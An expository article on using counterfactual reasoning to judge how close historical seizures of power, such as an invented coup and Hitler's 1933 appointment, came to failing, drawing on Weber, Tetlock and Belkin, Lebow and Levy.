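# Counterfactual analysis for estimating how close historical seizures of power came to failing

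## What it means to say a seizure of power nearly failed

Counterfactual analysis is reasoning about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Historians and political scientists use it mainly to study causes, because calling one event the cause of another usually implies that the second would not have happened without the first. They also use it to ask how easily an event could have turned out differently, including how close a successful coup, conquest or other seizure of power came to failing.

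Saying that a seizure of power "nearly failed" can mean several things, and these meanings support different conclusions, so people can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about what it shows. In one recurring dispute, one side points to a man who took a country with a small band of followers and concludes that power is easier to take than it looks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, makes this point in passing when it says that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The other side answers that the man was almost stopped, so his success is poor evidence about the prospects of the next person to try.

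### The basic terms

In an invented coup, a colonel in a small republic starts recruiting officers in March, and by June he can count on two of the army's twenty battalions. At 3:00 a.m. on 10 June he sends them into the capital. At 3:30 a storm cuts the telephone line to a barracks outside the city, where an armoured regiment loyal to the president is asleep. At 4:30 the president, who has slipped out of the palace, tries to call the regiment and finds the line dead. By noon the regiment's commander has heard only the colonel's broadcasts, and he declares his support for the colonel. The colonel takes the oath of office the next day and rules for nine years.

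A **counterfactual** is a claim about what would have happened if some fact of the past had been different, such as "if the line had held, the coup would have collapsed." The imagined change (the line holds) is the **antecedent**, and the outcome that supposedly follows (the coup collapses) is the **consequent**. A causal claim that links the two is a **connecting principle**. This example relies on at least two: that the regiment would have obeyed the president, and that two battalions could not have held the capital against tanks. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) warns against confusing the plausibility of the antecedent with that of the consequent. It is easy to imagine Al Gore winning the American presidency in 2000, since only a few disputed ballots in Florida would have to change, but it is harder to determine whether he would have stayed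 out of Iraq.

The storm is a good basis for a counterfactual because moving it changes little else. The **minimal-rewrite rule**, one of several criteria for good counterfactuals, requires the imagined change to alter as little of the historical record as possible. A **close-call counterfactual** is a claim that a small, realistic change would have produced a very different outcome, and a **hinge point** is a moment when such a change could have made the seizure fail. If the connecting principles are true, half past three on 10 June is a hinge point in the colonel's seizure of power.

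Even then the colonel's friends might have tried again in August and won. A **second-order counterfactual** is a later development that returns history to its original course after the imagined change. Levy's example is the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965, which many accounts treat as an important cause of American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, disagreed. He said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if this attack had not happened, a similar one soon would have.

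### Three claims in one phrase

Critics who say that the colonel nearly failed may mean that a small change would have reversed the outcome. If the storm had passed a kilometre to the north, the president's call would have gone through. They may mean that failure was probable at the time, so that a well-informed observer on the evening of 9 June would have bet against him. Or they may mean that people at the time expected him to fail, for example that his wife had packed for exile and the embassies had cabled home that the plot would fail.

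An outcome can be one small change away from what happened and still have been very improbable. In a lottery with a million six-digit tickets, 54 tickets differ from the winning one in exactly one digit. Before the draw, each of those 54 had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, the same as every other ticket.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine calls such outcomes "easy possibilities" because very little about the world would have to change for them to occur. Its other example is Alex Honnold, who climbed the cliff face of El Capitan without ropes. One misplaced foot would have killed him, yet his skill and training made a fall unlikely. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard bases his modal account of risk on this idea. In his account, the risk of an event depends on how close it is to what actually happens, not on how probable it is.

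In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) presented 105 people with Pritchard's central example. In one version, a hidden bomb will explode if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. In the other, it will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by an enormous distance, a minor football club beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the Queen starts speaking Polish during a speech. Pritchard sets the odds at fourteen million to one in both versions but regards the lottery bomb as clearly riskier. Respondents tended to prefer facing the second bomb, but most judged the two risks equal. Most people therefore kept closeness separate from probability when they were given the odds, but no such odds are available for a coup.

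When people are not given the odds, their use of the word "almost" is a poor guide to probability. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Understanding "almost"*, showed 40 people drawings of a boy throwing a ball towards a target area. Their agreement that the ball "almost reached" the target depended less on how far short it fell than on how much harder the boy would have had to throw it, which fits the idea that "almost" means a small change to the cause would have changed the outcome. In a later experiment, another 40 people saw a darts player's practice throws and then one throw that missed the centre. They were more willing to say that the player had almost hit the centre when bad practice throws had made a hit seem less likely. If people talk about coups in the same way, they will be most willing to say that a usurper almost failed when they had thought he was likely to succeed.

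"Could easily have failed" may be closer to a statement of probability than "nearly failed" is. The Psychonomic Society's *May the odds be ever in your favor!* describes experiments by Tiffany Doan, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman, who showed people losing scratch cards and the symbols the buyer had left covered. People agreed much more that the buyer "almost" won when one covered symbol was a winning one than when none was, but a second or third winning symbol raised agreement only a little. Agreement that the buyer "easily could have" won rose steadily with each winning symbol. These cards had lost, whereas a seizure of power that nearly failed succeeded, but Friedman (2024), in *Up and down*, reports evidence that the two phrases also differ when people compare an outcome with a worse alternative.

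A near miss is still some evidence about how probable failure was. *The effect of dynamic proximity cues on counterfactual plausibility* (2014) cites an experiment in which people thought the loser of a basketball-throwing contest was more likely to have won after losing by one point than after losing by fifteen. This was reasonable, since a narrow score suggests an even match. The strength of the evidence depends on how the near miss came about. Suppose a colonel's coup succeeds because the president's telephone line to the barracks is dead. If a storm brought the line down, and this happens only two or three nights a year, the colonel was lucky and failure had been likely. Suppose instead that a signals sergeant who had serviced the exchange for ten years cut the right cable out of forty in the dark. His hand passed within a centimetre of the wrong one, but a man with his experience seldom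 slips. The close-call counterfactual, that a small change would have saved the president, is true in both cases, but failure was much less likely in the second.

A seizure of power can also be likely to fail months beforehand and yet not come close to failing when it happens. Suppose observers in March had good reason to expect the colonel to fail, but in May the president cut the army's pay, and every regiment joined the colonel within an hour of the first shot. By the morning of 10 June, no small change would have stopped him.

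Historians can look up what contemporaries expected in letters, diaries and telegrams. Those expectations bear on how probable failure was, but contemporaries can be badly informed, and plotters try to keep them so. In some cases all the signs agree. Levy cites the battle of Salamis in 480 BCE, where the Greeks beat a much larger Persian force, as an example of a result that nobody had reason to expect from the balance of forces. The murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in 1914 was unlikely and also nearly failed. Lebow (2000) recounts in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* that an accomplice had already missed and that Gavrilo Princip was lamenting the failure when the archduke's car, after a wrong turn, stopped in front of him. Levy has no doubt that the attempt was more likely to fail than to succeed.

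### Why a probability needs a date and an outcome

The **success probability at a date** is the chance that a seizure would succeed, judged on the situation at a stated moment and without knowledge of the outcome. It changes as events unfold. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey distinguished the probability before an episode begins from the probability as it develops. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum explain this distinction with a penalty kick. A reliable penalty taker is likely to score before the kick, but likely to miss once the ball is heading for the post.

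The dates that matter most for a coup are the start of planning, the launch and the plotters' worst moment. Suppose that one plot in three is launched, that half of all launched coups put their leader in office, and that 60 percent of those leaders are still in office a year later. With no other information, a colonel who starts planning in March has about a 17 percent chance of taking office, which rises to 50 percent at the launch. His chance of taking office and holding it for a year is 10 percent in March and 30 percent at the launch. Both chances should drop at his worst moment, when the president is free and looking for a telephone. Estimates of 10 percent and 50 percent for the same coup can therefore be consistent, if the first is his chance in March of taking office and holding it for a year and the second is his chance at the launch of taking office.

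The date also determines which attempts are comparable, and therefore the **base rate**, which is the share of comparable attempts that succeeded. Historians can count launched coups fairly well, and these are the comparable attempts for a probability at launch. To estimate a probability at the start of planning, they would also have to count every plot that the police broke up or the plotters abandoned, and many of those left no trace.

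Taking office, holding it for a year and founding a lasting regime are different achievements, and a change that would have prevented one need not have prevented another. A claim that a seizure of power nearly failed should therefore specify which achievement was in doubt. Levy asks for the same precision in claims that there would have been no war if the archduke had survived Sarajevo. They should specify whether "no war" means no local war between Austria and Serbia or no world war, and whether it covers the summer of 1914 or the next several years. Lebow observes that many near misses in history would probably not have changed the result under study had they gone the other way. A bullet that just missed a coup leader may be one of them, if his deputy would have taken office in his place.

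A more distant outcome depends on more intermediate steps, and their probabilities multiply. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately extravagant case in which Mozart lives to old age, European art takes another course, and politics eventually changes with it. If five steps each have an even chance, the probability that all five occur is about 3 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a critic who goes from "the call could have gone through" to "the republic could have been spared nine years of dictatorship", because the second claim also requires that the regiment obey and win, and that nobody else succeed in August.

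### Chance and degree of belief

A probability can be a chance, which is a feature of the world, or a degree of belief, which is how confident a particular judge should be on particular evidence. A well-mixed drum of numbered balls has a stable chance of producing each number, and anyone can check it by repeating the draw. Ebert and colleagues mention a builder about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia. The wall either contains asbestos or it does not, and nothing random remains to happen, but the builder can still sensibly speak of a risk, given the age of the house. Ebert and colleagues hold that every judgement of risk rests on a body of evidence, usually that of the person judging. Philosophers have not settled whether risk always depends on evidence in this way. *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) discusses whether risk is objective or varies from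 one perspective to another.

At half past four on 10 June, the line to the barracks had been dead for an hour, so there was no chance that the call would go through. The colonel was still right to be afraid, because he did not know the line was dead.

Counterfactual methods can estimate how confident a careful judge should have been, at the stated date, that the seizure would succeed. They cannot measure the objective chance of success, because nobody can "rerun the tape of history", in Lebow's phrase. A base rate does not measure it either, since it comes from other coups, but a judge can start from it before looking at the details of the case.

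Coups resemble Pritchard's second bomb more than his first because their odds have to be judged rather than calculated. The odds of a lottery draw follow from the number of balls, but the odds of the horse, the football match and the sentence of Polish are a matter of opinion. Ebert and colleagues obtained a bookmaker's quote of 5,000 to 1 for a similar football result. They assumed the same odds for the other two events and treated all three as independent, which gave a probability of one in 125 billion, nearly nine thousand times smaller than Pritchard's figure.

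Such opinions can still be better or worse. If a judge gives each of a hundred events a 30 percent probability, about thirty of them should happen, so the judge's estimates can be checked over many cases, but not on a single coup. An estimate also depends on whose evidence the judge uses. A historian with the telephone company's log knows that the line was down and will rate the colonel's prospects at half past four higher than the ambassador did that night. Both estimates are legitimate as long as each judge states what they take as known.

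Historians estimating how close a seizure of power came to failing must set aside their knowledge of how it ended. This is hard because of **hindsight bias**, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Lebow cites the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's finding that people who know a result have difficulty recalling that they were ever unsure of it. Experts had thought peace between Egypt and Israel and a peaceful end to the Cold War improbable, but afterwards many described both as all but inevitable. The usurpers people cite as precedents are those who won, so the bias makes their victories look more certain than they were.

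**Unpacking**, or splitting a broad outcome into the specific ways it could occur, has the opposite effect and tends to raise the total probability that people give the outcome. People may say that the colonel was unlikely to fail, but they will probably find failure much easier to believe in when asked about the telephone line, the palace guard, the regiment's commander and a nervous lieutenant with the wrong map. Lebow describes an experiment in which people who read imagined accounts of what might happen to patients after therapy rated those futures as more likely than people who had not read them did, even when the experimenters told the readers that the accounts were entirely hypothetical.

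## The rules for a disciplined counterfactual

A historian who knows about hindsight bias and unpacking still has to decide which stories about the colonel's downfall deserve attention. Scholars have proposed rules for this choice since Max Weber took up the problem in 1905.

### Weber on objective possibility

Weber, the German sociologist, was criticising Eduard Meyer, a historian of the ancient world. Meyer had written that Hannibal, Frederick the Great and Bismarck each brought on a war by a decision he could have made differently, but he dismissed the question of whether the wars would have come anyway as unanswerable and superfluous. Weber replied that a historian who refuses this question cannot say how much the decision mattered. He also pointed out that Meyer had answered such a question himself when writing about the two shots in front of the royal palace in Berlin that set off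 the street fighting of March 1848. Meyer thought it irrelevant who had fired them because any accident would have started the conflict in that situation, which is a claim about what would have happened without the shots.

In Weber's method, a historian imagines one or a few elements of a situation changed or absent, and asks whether general rules of experience would still lead one to expect the same result in the respects that matter. If they allow a different result, that result was an "objective possibility". The historian needs both facts about the situation and rules about how people tend to react in such situations. For the colonel's coup, the facts include the telephone company's log and the position of the armoured regiment, and the rules cover what officers usually do when their president rings before dawn.

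Calling an outcome "possible" in this sense is a claim to knowledge, whereas someone who says it is possible that the train has already gone means only that he does not know. When Meyer judged that a Persian victory at Marathon could have given Greece a priestly culture under Persian protection, he relied on the knowledge that Greece already had oracles and mystery cults and that the Persians used national religions as instruments of rule wherever they could.

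Weber also held that possibility comes in degrees. He took from the physiologist Johannes von Kries a distinction between adequate and chance causation. A set of conditions is an adequate cause of an outcome if it would have produced that outcome in the great majority of imaginable combinations with other circumstances. If it would not have, and the outcome depended on some particular fact, the causation was by chance. Suppose the army was so angry about its pay that nearly any plotter could have overthrown the president on nearly any night. Then the anger was an adequate cause of the coup, and the storm made little difference. If the colonel would usually have lost without the storm, his success was a case of chance causation.

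This is close to asking how near a seizure of power came to failing, which Weber thought could not be answered with a number. A gambler can measure how far a loaded die favours one face by throwing it many times. Weber thought historians could not measure chances in this way, but could still compare their degrees by imagining many variations of the circumstances. He would have accepted that the colonel was luckier than most usurpers, but not that the colonel had a 40 percent chance of success. However, he was thinking of chances like those of dice, and a judge who offers 40 percent as a degree of belief is making a weaker claim than the one Weber rejected.

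Reiss (2009) argues in *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* that historians who follow Weber's method find "difference makers" rather than causes in the philosopher's sense. The distinction matters little here, because a claim that a coup nearly failed is a claim about what would have made a difference.

Lebow traces the minimal-rewrite rule to Weber's essay. His reason is that the more a historian changes the values, goals and surroundings of the people involved, the harder it becomes to predict what they would have done. A storm that passes to the north does not change the president, the colonel or the regiment's commander, so what historians know about them still applies.

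### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, and Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, wrote the list from which most later authors start. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria:

1. Clarity. State which fact changes and which outcome follows, and change one cause at a time. "If the telephone line had held until dawn, the president would still have been in office on 11 June" is clear, and "with a little luck the republic would have survived" is not.
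2. Logical consistency, or cotenability. Spell out the connecting principles, which must be compatible with one another and with the antecedent. A critic who says that the coup would have collapsed if the president had moved the armoured regiment into the capital in May cannot also assume that the colonel would still have marched on 10 June, if his plan relied on the regiment's absence.
3. Historical consistency, which is the minimal-rewrite rule. Alter as few well-established facts as possible. Moving a storm by a kilometre leaves the republic as it was, whereas giving the president a loyal officer corps rewrites twenty years of its politics.
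4. Theoretical consistency. Use connecting principles that agree with well-established theory. If political scientists agreed that officers in a coup wait to see who is winning, anyone who claimed that the regiment's commander would have obeyed at once would have to explain why he was different.
5. Statistical consistency. Use connecting principles that agree with well-established statistical findings. The claim that two battalions could not have held the capital would look weak if most coups launched with a tenth of the army had succeeded.
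6. Projectability. Use connecting principles with consequences that researchers can test elsewhere. If a call from the president is enough to bring out a loyal regiment, coups in other countries should fail more often when the president reaches a working telephone.

Projectability is meant to exclude generalisations that are true only by accident. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Futures of Science, 2020), a commentary on the six criteria, gives the example of a man who owns only Adidas shirts. The generalisation that all his shirts are Adidas is true, but the gift of one Nike shirt would make it false. "Every plot in this republic has failed in dry weather" might be true in the same way, and it would not help anyone judge how a dry night would have affected the colonel's chances.

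It is hard to specify a counterfactual clearly because the same change can come about in several ways. If there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen because his children had finished it, the commentator would have eaten bread. If there had been none because he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Levy finds the same difficulty at Sarajevo. Austria's response, and so the likelihood of war, might have depended on whether Princip fired and missed, killed only the archduke's wife, never fired, or never joined a plot. In the colonel's case, the line could hold because the storm misses it or because the president laid a second cable, but a second cable would suggest that he expected trouble and had taken other precautions as well. Futures of Science recommends choosing the version of the change that has no side effects, which here is the storm missing the line.

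An antecedent can be cotenable with the connecting principles even if those principles would not have led anyone to expect it. A colony of 1,000 bacteria that doubles every hour has 4,000 members after two hours. It could not have had 8,000 by then, but the same doubling rate still implies that 8,000 would have become 16,000 an hour later. Similarly, a historian may imagine that a cautious president acted boldly on one night, as long as the reasoning about what followed does not depend on his caution.

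The requirements that counterfactuals fit established theory and statistics have caused more trouble. Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that "each school of thought can foster its own favorite set of supporting counterfactuals". They hoped that testing would reduce the number of schools, but few theories of politics would survive a strict test. Critics have attacked even the hypothesis that democracies do not fight one another, over its samples, its definitions and the other factors that might explain the pattern. Futures of Science objects that if scholars must discard every theory with such flaws, they will have to give up counterfactual reasoning altogether. It proposes that they work out what each serious theory implies and map the resulting range of alternative histories. For a coup, they would write one account in which soldiers side with whoever pays them and another in which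 they side with whoever seems to be winning, and note where the two agree.

Levy still makes theory central but sets a lower standard. He treats statistical consistency and projectability as parts of theoretical consistency, since a generalisation that lacks them is not well established. He also accepts generalisations that hold only under certain conditions, and he accepts documents in place of statistics, because leaders sometimes leave traces of what they intended to do in various contingencies. If the regiment's commander had written to his brother in May that he would drive his tanks to the palace as soon as the president asked, that letter would be better evidence than any general theory of military obedience.

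### What counts as a small change

The minimal-rewrite rule matters most for claims of near-failure. Futures of Science denies that every counterfactual must follow it, because a far-fetched change can still reveal what explains what. But it gives two reasons for keeping the rule in practice. Historians can seldom find real cases to compare with a far-fetched change, and it takes a small change to show that an outcome could easily have been different.

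Levy also argues that a rewrite is better the more probable the imagined change was beforehand and the less probable the event it replaces. Changing one digit on a lottery ticket is a small change, but the new ticket was no more likely to win than the old one. The storm example does better on this test. If storms bring the line down on two or three nights a year, the line was far more likely to be working than down on 10 June, so the counterfactual replaces an unlikely event with the expected one.

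He also has a test for choices that leaders did not make. Suppose a police report about troop movements reached the palace at midnight and the president did nothing. If the report lay unread because a clerk had gone home ill, imagining that the president read it and acted is a minimal rewrite, because an accident interrupted a system that normally worked. If the president read it but kept the regiment in barracks because he feared that tanks in the streets would turn the rest of the army against him, the rewrite is no longer minimal, because a historian would have to change either his judgement or the political conditions behind it to make him act.

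Lebow warns against judging a counterfactual only by the number of changes it makes. Several small, realistic changes may make a better counterfactual than a single unrealistic one, particularly if they lead more directly to the outcome. A small change can also be arbitrary. Pascal suggested that the history of Rome might have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been ugly, and the historian Niall Ferguson scorns the idea because it derives great consequences from a trivial cause. Lebow does not object to trivial causes. In 1572, for example, the duke of Alba fell ill while his army was besieging the Dutch town of Haarlem, and his inexperienced son took over, refused the town's offer to surrender on terms and so prolonged the Dutch revolt against Spain. Lebow objects to the Cleopatra example because there was no particular reason for her nose to be different. In a good counterfactual, something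 in the situation must be able to bring about the change.

### Lebow's eight criteria

In 2000 the political scientist Lebow published a list of eight criteria. He took clarity, cotenability, historical consistency and theoretical consistency from Tetlock and Belkin, but dropped their criteria of statistical consistency and projectability. He also weakened theoretical consistency. Because he believes that history, comparative politics and international relations have few if any generally accepted theories, he asks only that authors state the theories, findings and assumptions they rely on, so that readers can judge them.

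Lebow made the clarity rule more demanding by requiring an author to also name the conditions that the change would have needed. Some historians have argued that public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Lebow points out that towns would have had to believe that human action could affect the spread of disease, and would have needed the power to stop trade against the wishes of rich merchants. Large-scale quarantine against plague came only in the eighteenth century.

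He took a warning against the conjunction fallacy from later work by Tetlock. The fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. He also added three points of his own about what else changes when one thing does.

One rule is that enabling counterfactuals, the further changes needed to make an antecedent possible, must not undermine it. Suppose the president had a working line because he had suspected a plot for weeks. The counterfactual then also requires that he did not act on his suspicion in other ways, such as by arresting the colonel.

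Another rule is to recognise that causes are interconnected. Lebow compares history to a spring mattress, in which cutting one spring shifts the rest. If Richard Nixon had won the close American election of 1960, he might well have answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba with an air strike, since he was more hawkish than John F. Kennedy. But for the same reason, he would probably have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Fidel Castro would then have fallen, and the Soviets would have had no communist Cuba in which to place missiles.

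The last addition is to consider second-order counterfactuals. The Spanish Armada of 1588 is a useful case because it was an attempt to take over a country. Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, whose work Lebow cites, argue that better weather, better communications or different decisions by local commanders might have put a Spanish army ashore in England. Lebow thinks it would almost certainly have conquered the country. But Spain's empire was overextended, and its next king, Philip III, was far less capable. Martin and Parker believe England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon. So Spain may have come close to conquering England, but not to holding it for long.

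These criteria apply to **plausible-world counterfactuals**, whose antecedents are realistic given the technology, culture and circumstances of the time and have a real chance of leading to the stated consequent. A **miracle counterfactual**, a term Lebow credits to the political scientist James Fearon, does not need a realistic antecedent. One of Tetlock and Belkin's examples is that NATO would not have allowed the slaughter of Bosnians if they had been dolphins. John Mueller's scholarly argument that the United States and the Soviet Union would have stayed at peace without nuclear weapons is also a miracle counterfactual, because removing the weapons would mean changing a century of science and politics.

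Miracle counterfactuals can expose a double standard or test a theory. Asking whether the colonel would have won in a republic without an army may help a political scientist understand what armies contribute to coups. But it cannot show that he nearly lost, because no such republic was possible on 10 June.

Ten years later, *Forbidden Fruit* (Lebow, 2010) developed protocols for these thought experiments and applied them to the origins of the First World War and the end of the Cold War. The principles changed little. Levy cites the book on changes that supposedly alter only one thing, on enabling and second-order counterfactuals, and on the improbability of specific long-range consequences, but Lebow had already made each of these points in 2000. The book added the long applications, along with surveys and experiments. In an interview that year, Lebow (2010) said that historians cannot write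 good history without counterfactuals but smuggle them into their narratives, "often unreflexively and badly".

Participants in events reason no better. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, Lebow (2009) describes interviews he and Richard Herrmann held with American, Soviet and European politicians, diplomats and officers who had helped to end the Cold War. Almost all of them believed that it had to end when and how it did. Yet they also insisted that the events in which they had played leading parts, such as arms control or German unification, could easily have gone differently without their skill and their relationships with their counterparts. They seemed unaware of the contradiction and struggled to resolve it when the interviewers pressed them. A historian should be ready for a colonel's memoirs of a coup to claim both that the regime was bound to fall and that only his own nerve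 prevented disaster on the night.

### How strict the rules should be

Fearon proposed a tighter rule in his contribution to Tetlock and Belkin's volume. He argued that scholars should consider only counterfactuals in which cause and effect are close together in time and, in some sense, in space, and in which the change would bring about the intended result and little else. He based the argument on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Societies are more complicated than these grids, and even a very simple automaton can behave regularly over a few steps but irregularly over many.

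Lebow answers that the rule would exclude some of the most important uses of counterfactuals, since almost every change has several consequences. He adds that scholars could follow it only if they already knew which consequences a change would have, and quotes the political scientist Steven Weber's remark that if we knew this "we would no longer need counterfactuals". Levy takes a middle position, allowing longer chains but wanting authors to admit that their confidence should fall with every link.

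Claims about near-failure can usually meet Fearon's standard. In the colonel's case, less than eight hours passed between the president's attempt to call the regiment and its commander's declaration for the colonel, and everything that mattered happened in or near one city. As a fallback, Fearon suggested that even when nobody can say what a change would have led to, it may be possible to show that the actual outcome would not have occurred. A critic of the colonel's reputation needs only this weaker conclusion, and does not have to show whether the president would then have called elections or hanged the plotters.

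The psychologist Robyn Dawes set a different condition, that a counterfactual inference is justified only if it belongs to a system of statistical relationships for which there is reasonable evidence. Levy mentions American football as a field where this is realistic. Analysts can estimate each team's chance of winning at every moment of a game, so they can reasonably say how much a dropped pass reduced a team's chance. There is no comparable record of coups for estimating the effect of a detail such as the president's telephone being dead.

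Levy therefore thinks that Dawes goes too far. He asks what statistics could settle whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq. In a book on that question, Frank Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion, the failures of American intelligence and the probable behaviour of Saddam Hussein, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Lebow objects that political statistics can contain the opinions of whoever compiled them. Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller found that American writing on Iran often treated an ideological conviction about another country's motives as a base rate. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found the same bias in data on deterrence, where it affected which episodes researchers included and which they counted as Western successes.

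Coups are easier to classify than successful deterrence because it is usually clear who holds power a week later. We can therefore meet Dawes's standard when estimating how often launched coups succeed. It is much harder to meet for a single step in a particular coup, such as whether a given commander would have obeyed the president.

In *Virtual History*, Ferguson admits only alternatives that contemporaries considered and recorded in a form that historians accept as a source. He wants to recover the past as people saw it then, when several futures still seemed open. Lebow objects that the rule would exclude accidents, illness, weather and impulsive acts, and would favour literate elites who felt safe enough to write down their thoughts. Levy adds that records get lost, and the historian Paul Schroeder would also examine possibilities that contemporaries failed to see. Ferguson did not keep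 to the rule himself. In *The Pity of War* he suggests that a larger German army might have averted war in 1914, although the German chancellor never seriously considered the plan for such an army and Ferguson calls the spending "politically impossible".

Ferguson's rule works especially badly for seizures of power because plotters have good reason to write nothing down. It also excludes chance events like the storm, which nobody in the palace considered as an option. A weaker version is still useful, since a written plan to call out the regiment in an emergency would make it much more credible that the president would have done so.

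Other historians reject the whole exercise. E. H. Carr, the British historian of the Soviet Union, called counterfactuals "parlour games". In Levy's summary, critics consider them arbitrary in their choice of turning point, speculative about what follows, and self-serving in their conclusions. Richard Evans develops the last charge in *Altered Pasts*, where he finds wishful thinking throughout the genre. An early example is the Roman historian Livy's argument that Alexander the Great would have lost if he had invaded Rome, which some scholars read as a veiled criticism of the emperor Augustus. Lebow reports that during the Cold War, specialists on the Soviet Union commonly invented counterfactuals that suited their school of thought.

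Carr's objection is easy to answer because he used counterfactuals himself. He described the study of history as a study of causes, and he argued that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution. As Lebow points out, the claim about Stalin implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. The rules also partly address the charge that turning points are arbitrary, because an author must show how the change could have come about.

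Self-serving counterfactuals are harder to deal with. The problem would be fatal if the method always found that history could have gone otherwise, but Harvey concluded that a President Gore would have changed little, and Schroeder concluded that avoiding the First World War would have taken too many changes, each too difficult. Levy therefore objects to Evans's definition of counterfactuals as changes that lead to a different outcome, because it rules out such findings in advance. He concedes, though, that scholars who stress contingency and scholars who stress social structure often reach opposite conclusions about the same case. He proposes testing each counterfactual against its rivals. Someone who believes that the regiment would have crushed the coup should also make the best case that the colonel would have won despite a working telephone, and say which facts favour one over the other.

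### Why long stories are improbable and failure may not be

The arithmetic behind Lebow's warning about conjunctions is simple multiplication. If an outcome takes *n* steps, its probability is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the probability of a step once all the earlier steps have happened. Lebow's story about Mozart, with its five even chances, comes to 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. Its last step, from art to politics, conceals others, such as reforms that hold Austria-Hungary together and a Germany satisfied with its position in Europe. Eight steps at 50 percent give 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. Long stories are not always this improbable, however. If each step had a probability of 90 percent, five steps would give 59 percent and eight would give 43 percent.

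The same can be done with a story about the colonel's defeat. Seen from midnight on 9 June, the story might be that the line holds, the commander believes that the caller is really the president, he decides to obey, his tanks reach the capital in time, and they win. If each step has an even chance, the story has a probability of about 3 percent. An admirer of the colonel might conclude from this that he was never in much danger.

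That conclusion does not follow, because the tanks were only one of the things that could have stopped him. A sentry could have recognised him at a checkpoint, one of his two battalion commanders could have lost his nerve, or the palace guard could have shot him on the stairs. Suppose there were twenty such stories, each with a probability of 3.1 percent, and no two could happen together. The probability that the colonel would fail would then be about 62 percent, even though each story would be very unlikely.

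The colonel's actual victory also depended on an improbable sequence of events: a storm at half past three, a president who slipped out of the palace but reached nobody, and a commander who heard only one side's broadcasts. Comparing the probability of one detailed failure with that of every kind of success therefore biases the comparison against failure. Lebow argues more generally that the low probability of any particular alternative does not show that the actual world was inevitable. He asks authors to say whether they mean a specific alternative world, a set of worlds with some feature in common, or any world except the actual one. "The colonel would have failed" covers a much larger set of worlds than "the republic would have enjoyed nine years of honest government."

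Listing more ways a seizure of power could have failed does not by itself make failure more probable. Many of these scenarios overlap. A battalion commander might lose his nerve on the same night that a sentry recognises the colonel, and a careless judge will count that night twice. People who add up separate guesses about many vivid dangers can even reach a total above 100 percent, which is the most obvious form of unpacking.

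Lebow says his criteria help researchers to "weed out poor counterfactuals", chiefly those that are unclear or incomplete, but cannot validate the ones that remain. One historian may argue that if the line had held, the commander would have obeyed and crushed the coup. Another may argue that he would have promised to come, waited to see who was winning, and joined the colonel by noon. Although at least one of them is wrong, both can state their assumptions, change only the weather, and allow for what might have happened next.

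This does not trouble Lebow much, because he values counterfactuals mainly for making scholars more alert to contingency and to gaps in their theories. He agrees with Steven Weber that they serve better as "learning devices" than as data points in an explanation. But anyone who estimates probabilities from near-failures is using counterfactuals as data points, so it matters which of the two historians is right about the commander.

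## Hitler's appointment as chancellor, January 1933

Adolf Hitler's appointment as German chancellor on 30 January 1933 is a better case for trying out the rules than the colonel's coup. The coup is invented, so there is no record of what the regiment's commander was thinking. A handful of men made the decision to appoint Hitler, and they left cabinet minutes, diaries and sworn testimony about it. It was a lawful appointment rather than a coup, and Hitler needed another year and a half to remove the last checks on his power.

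### The events

From 1930, German chancellors had no majority of their own in the Reichstag, the national parliament, and governed through emergency decrees signed by President Paul von Hindenburg. Kolb and Pyta, in *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter den Regierungen Papen und Schleicher*, a study of how the last two governments before Hitler planned for a state of emergency, explain why this arrangement broke down. The Reichstag could cancel the decrees or vote the chancellor out. Heinrich Brüning governed until 1932 because the Social Democrats chose to tolerate him. His successors, Franz von Papen and General Kurt von Schleicher, lacked that protection and could not risk letting the Reichstag meet. Hindenburg could dissolve it, but the constitution then required an election within sixty days.

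The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in 1928 and, after the Depression struck, 37.4 percent in July 1932, which made it the largest party. Hitler demanded the chancellorship, but Hindenburg offered him only the vice-chancellorship. At the next election, on 6 November, the party lost two million votes and fell to 33.1 percent. An essay in The New York Review of Books on three recent histories of the period describes the party that winter as deep in debt and demoralised. Schleicher, who became chancellor in early December, hoped to split the party by offering the vice-chancellorship to its chief organiser, Gregor Strasser. Hitler forbade any cooperation, and Strasser resigned his party offices on 8 December.

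Papen blamed Schleicher for his own fall as chancellor. On 4 January he met Hitler secretly at the Cologne home of the banker Kurt von Schröder to discuss a joint government, which each of them wanted to lead. Over the following weeks Papen gave way and pressed Hindenburg to accept Hitler. Schleicher had meanwhile run out of possible allies. On 16 January his cabinet agreed to a plan to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone the election beyond the required sixty days. Hindenburg rejected the delay on 23 January. On 28 January, three days before the Reichstag was due to meet, he refused to dissolve it at all, and Schleicher resigned.

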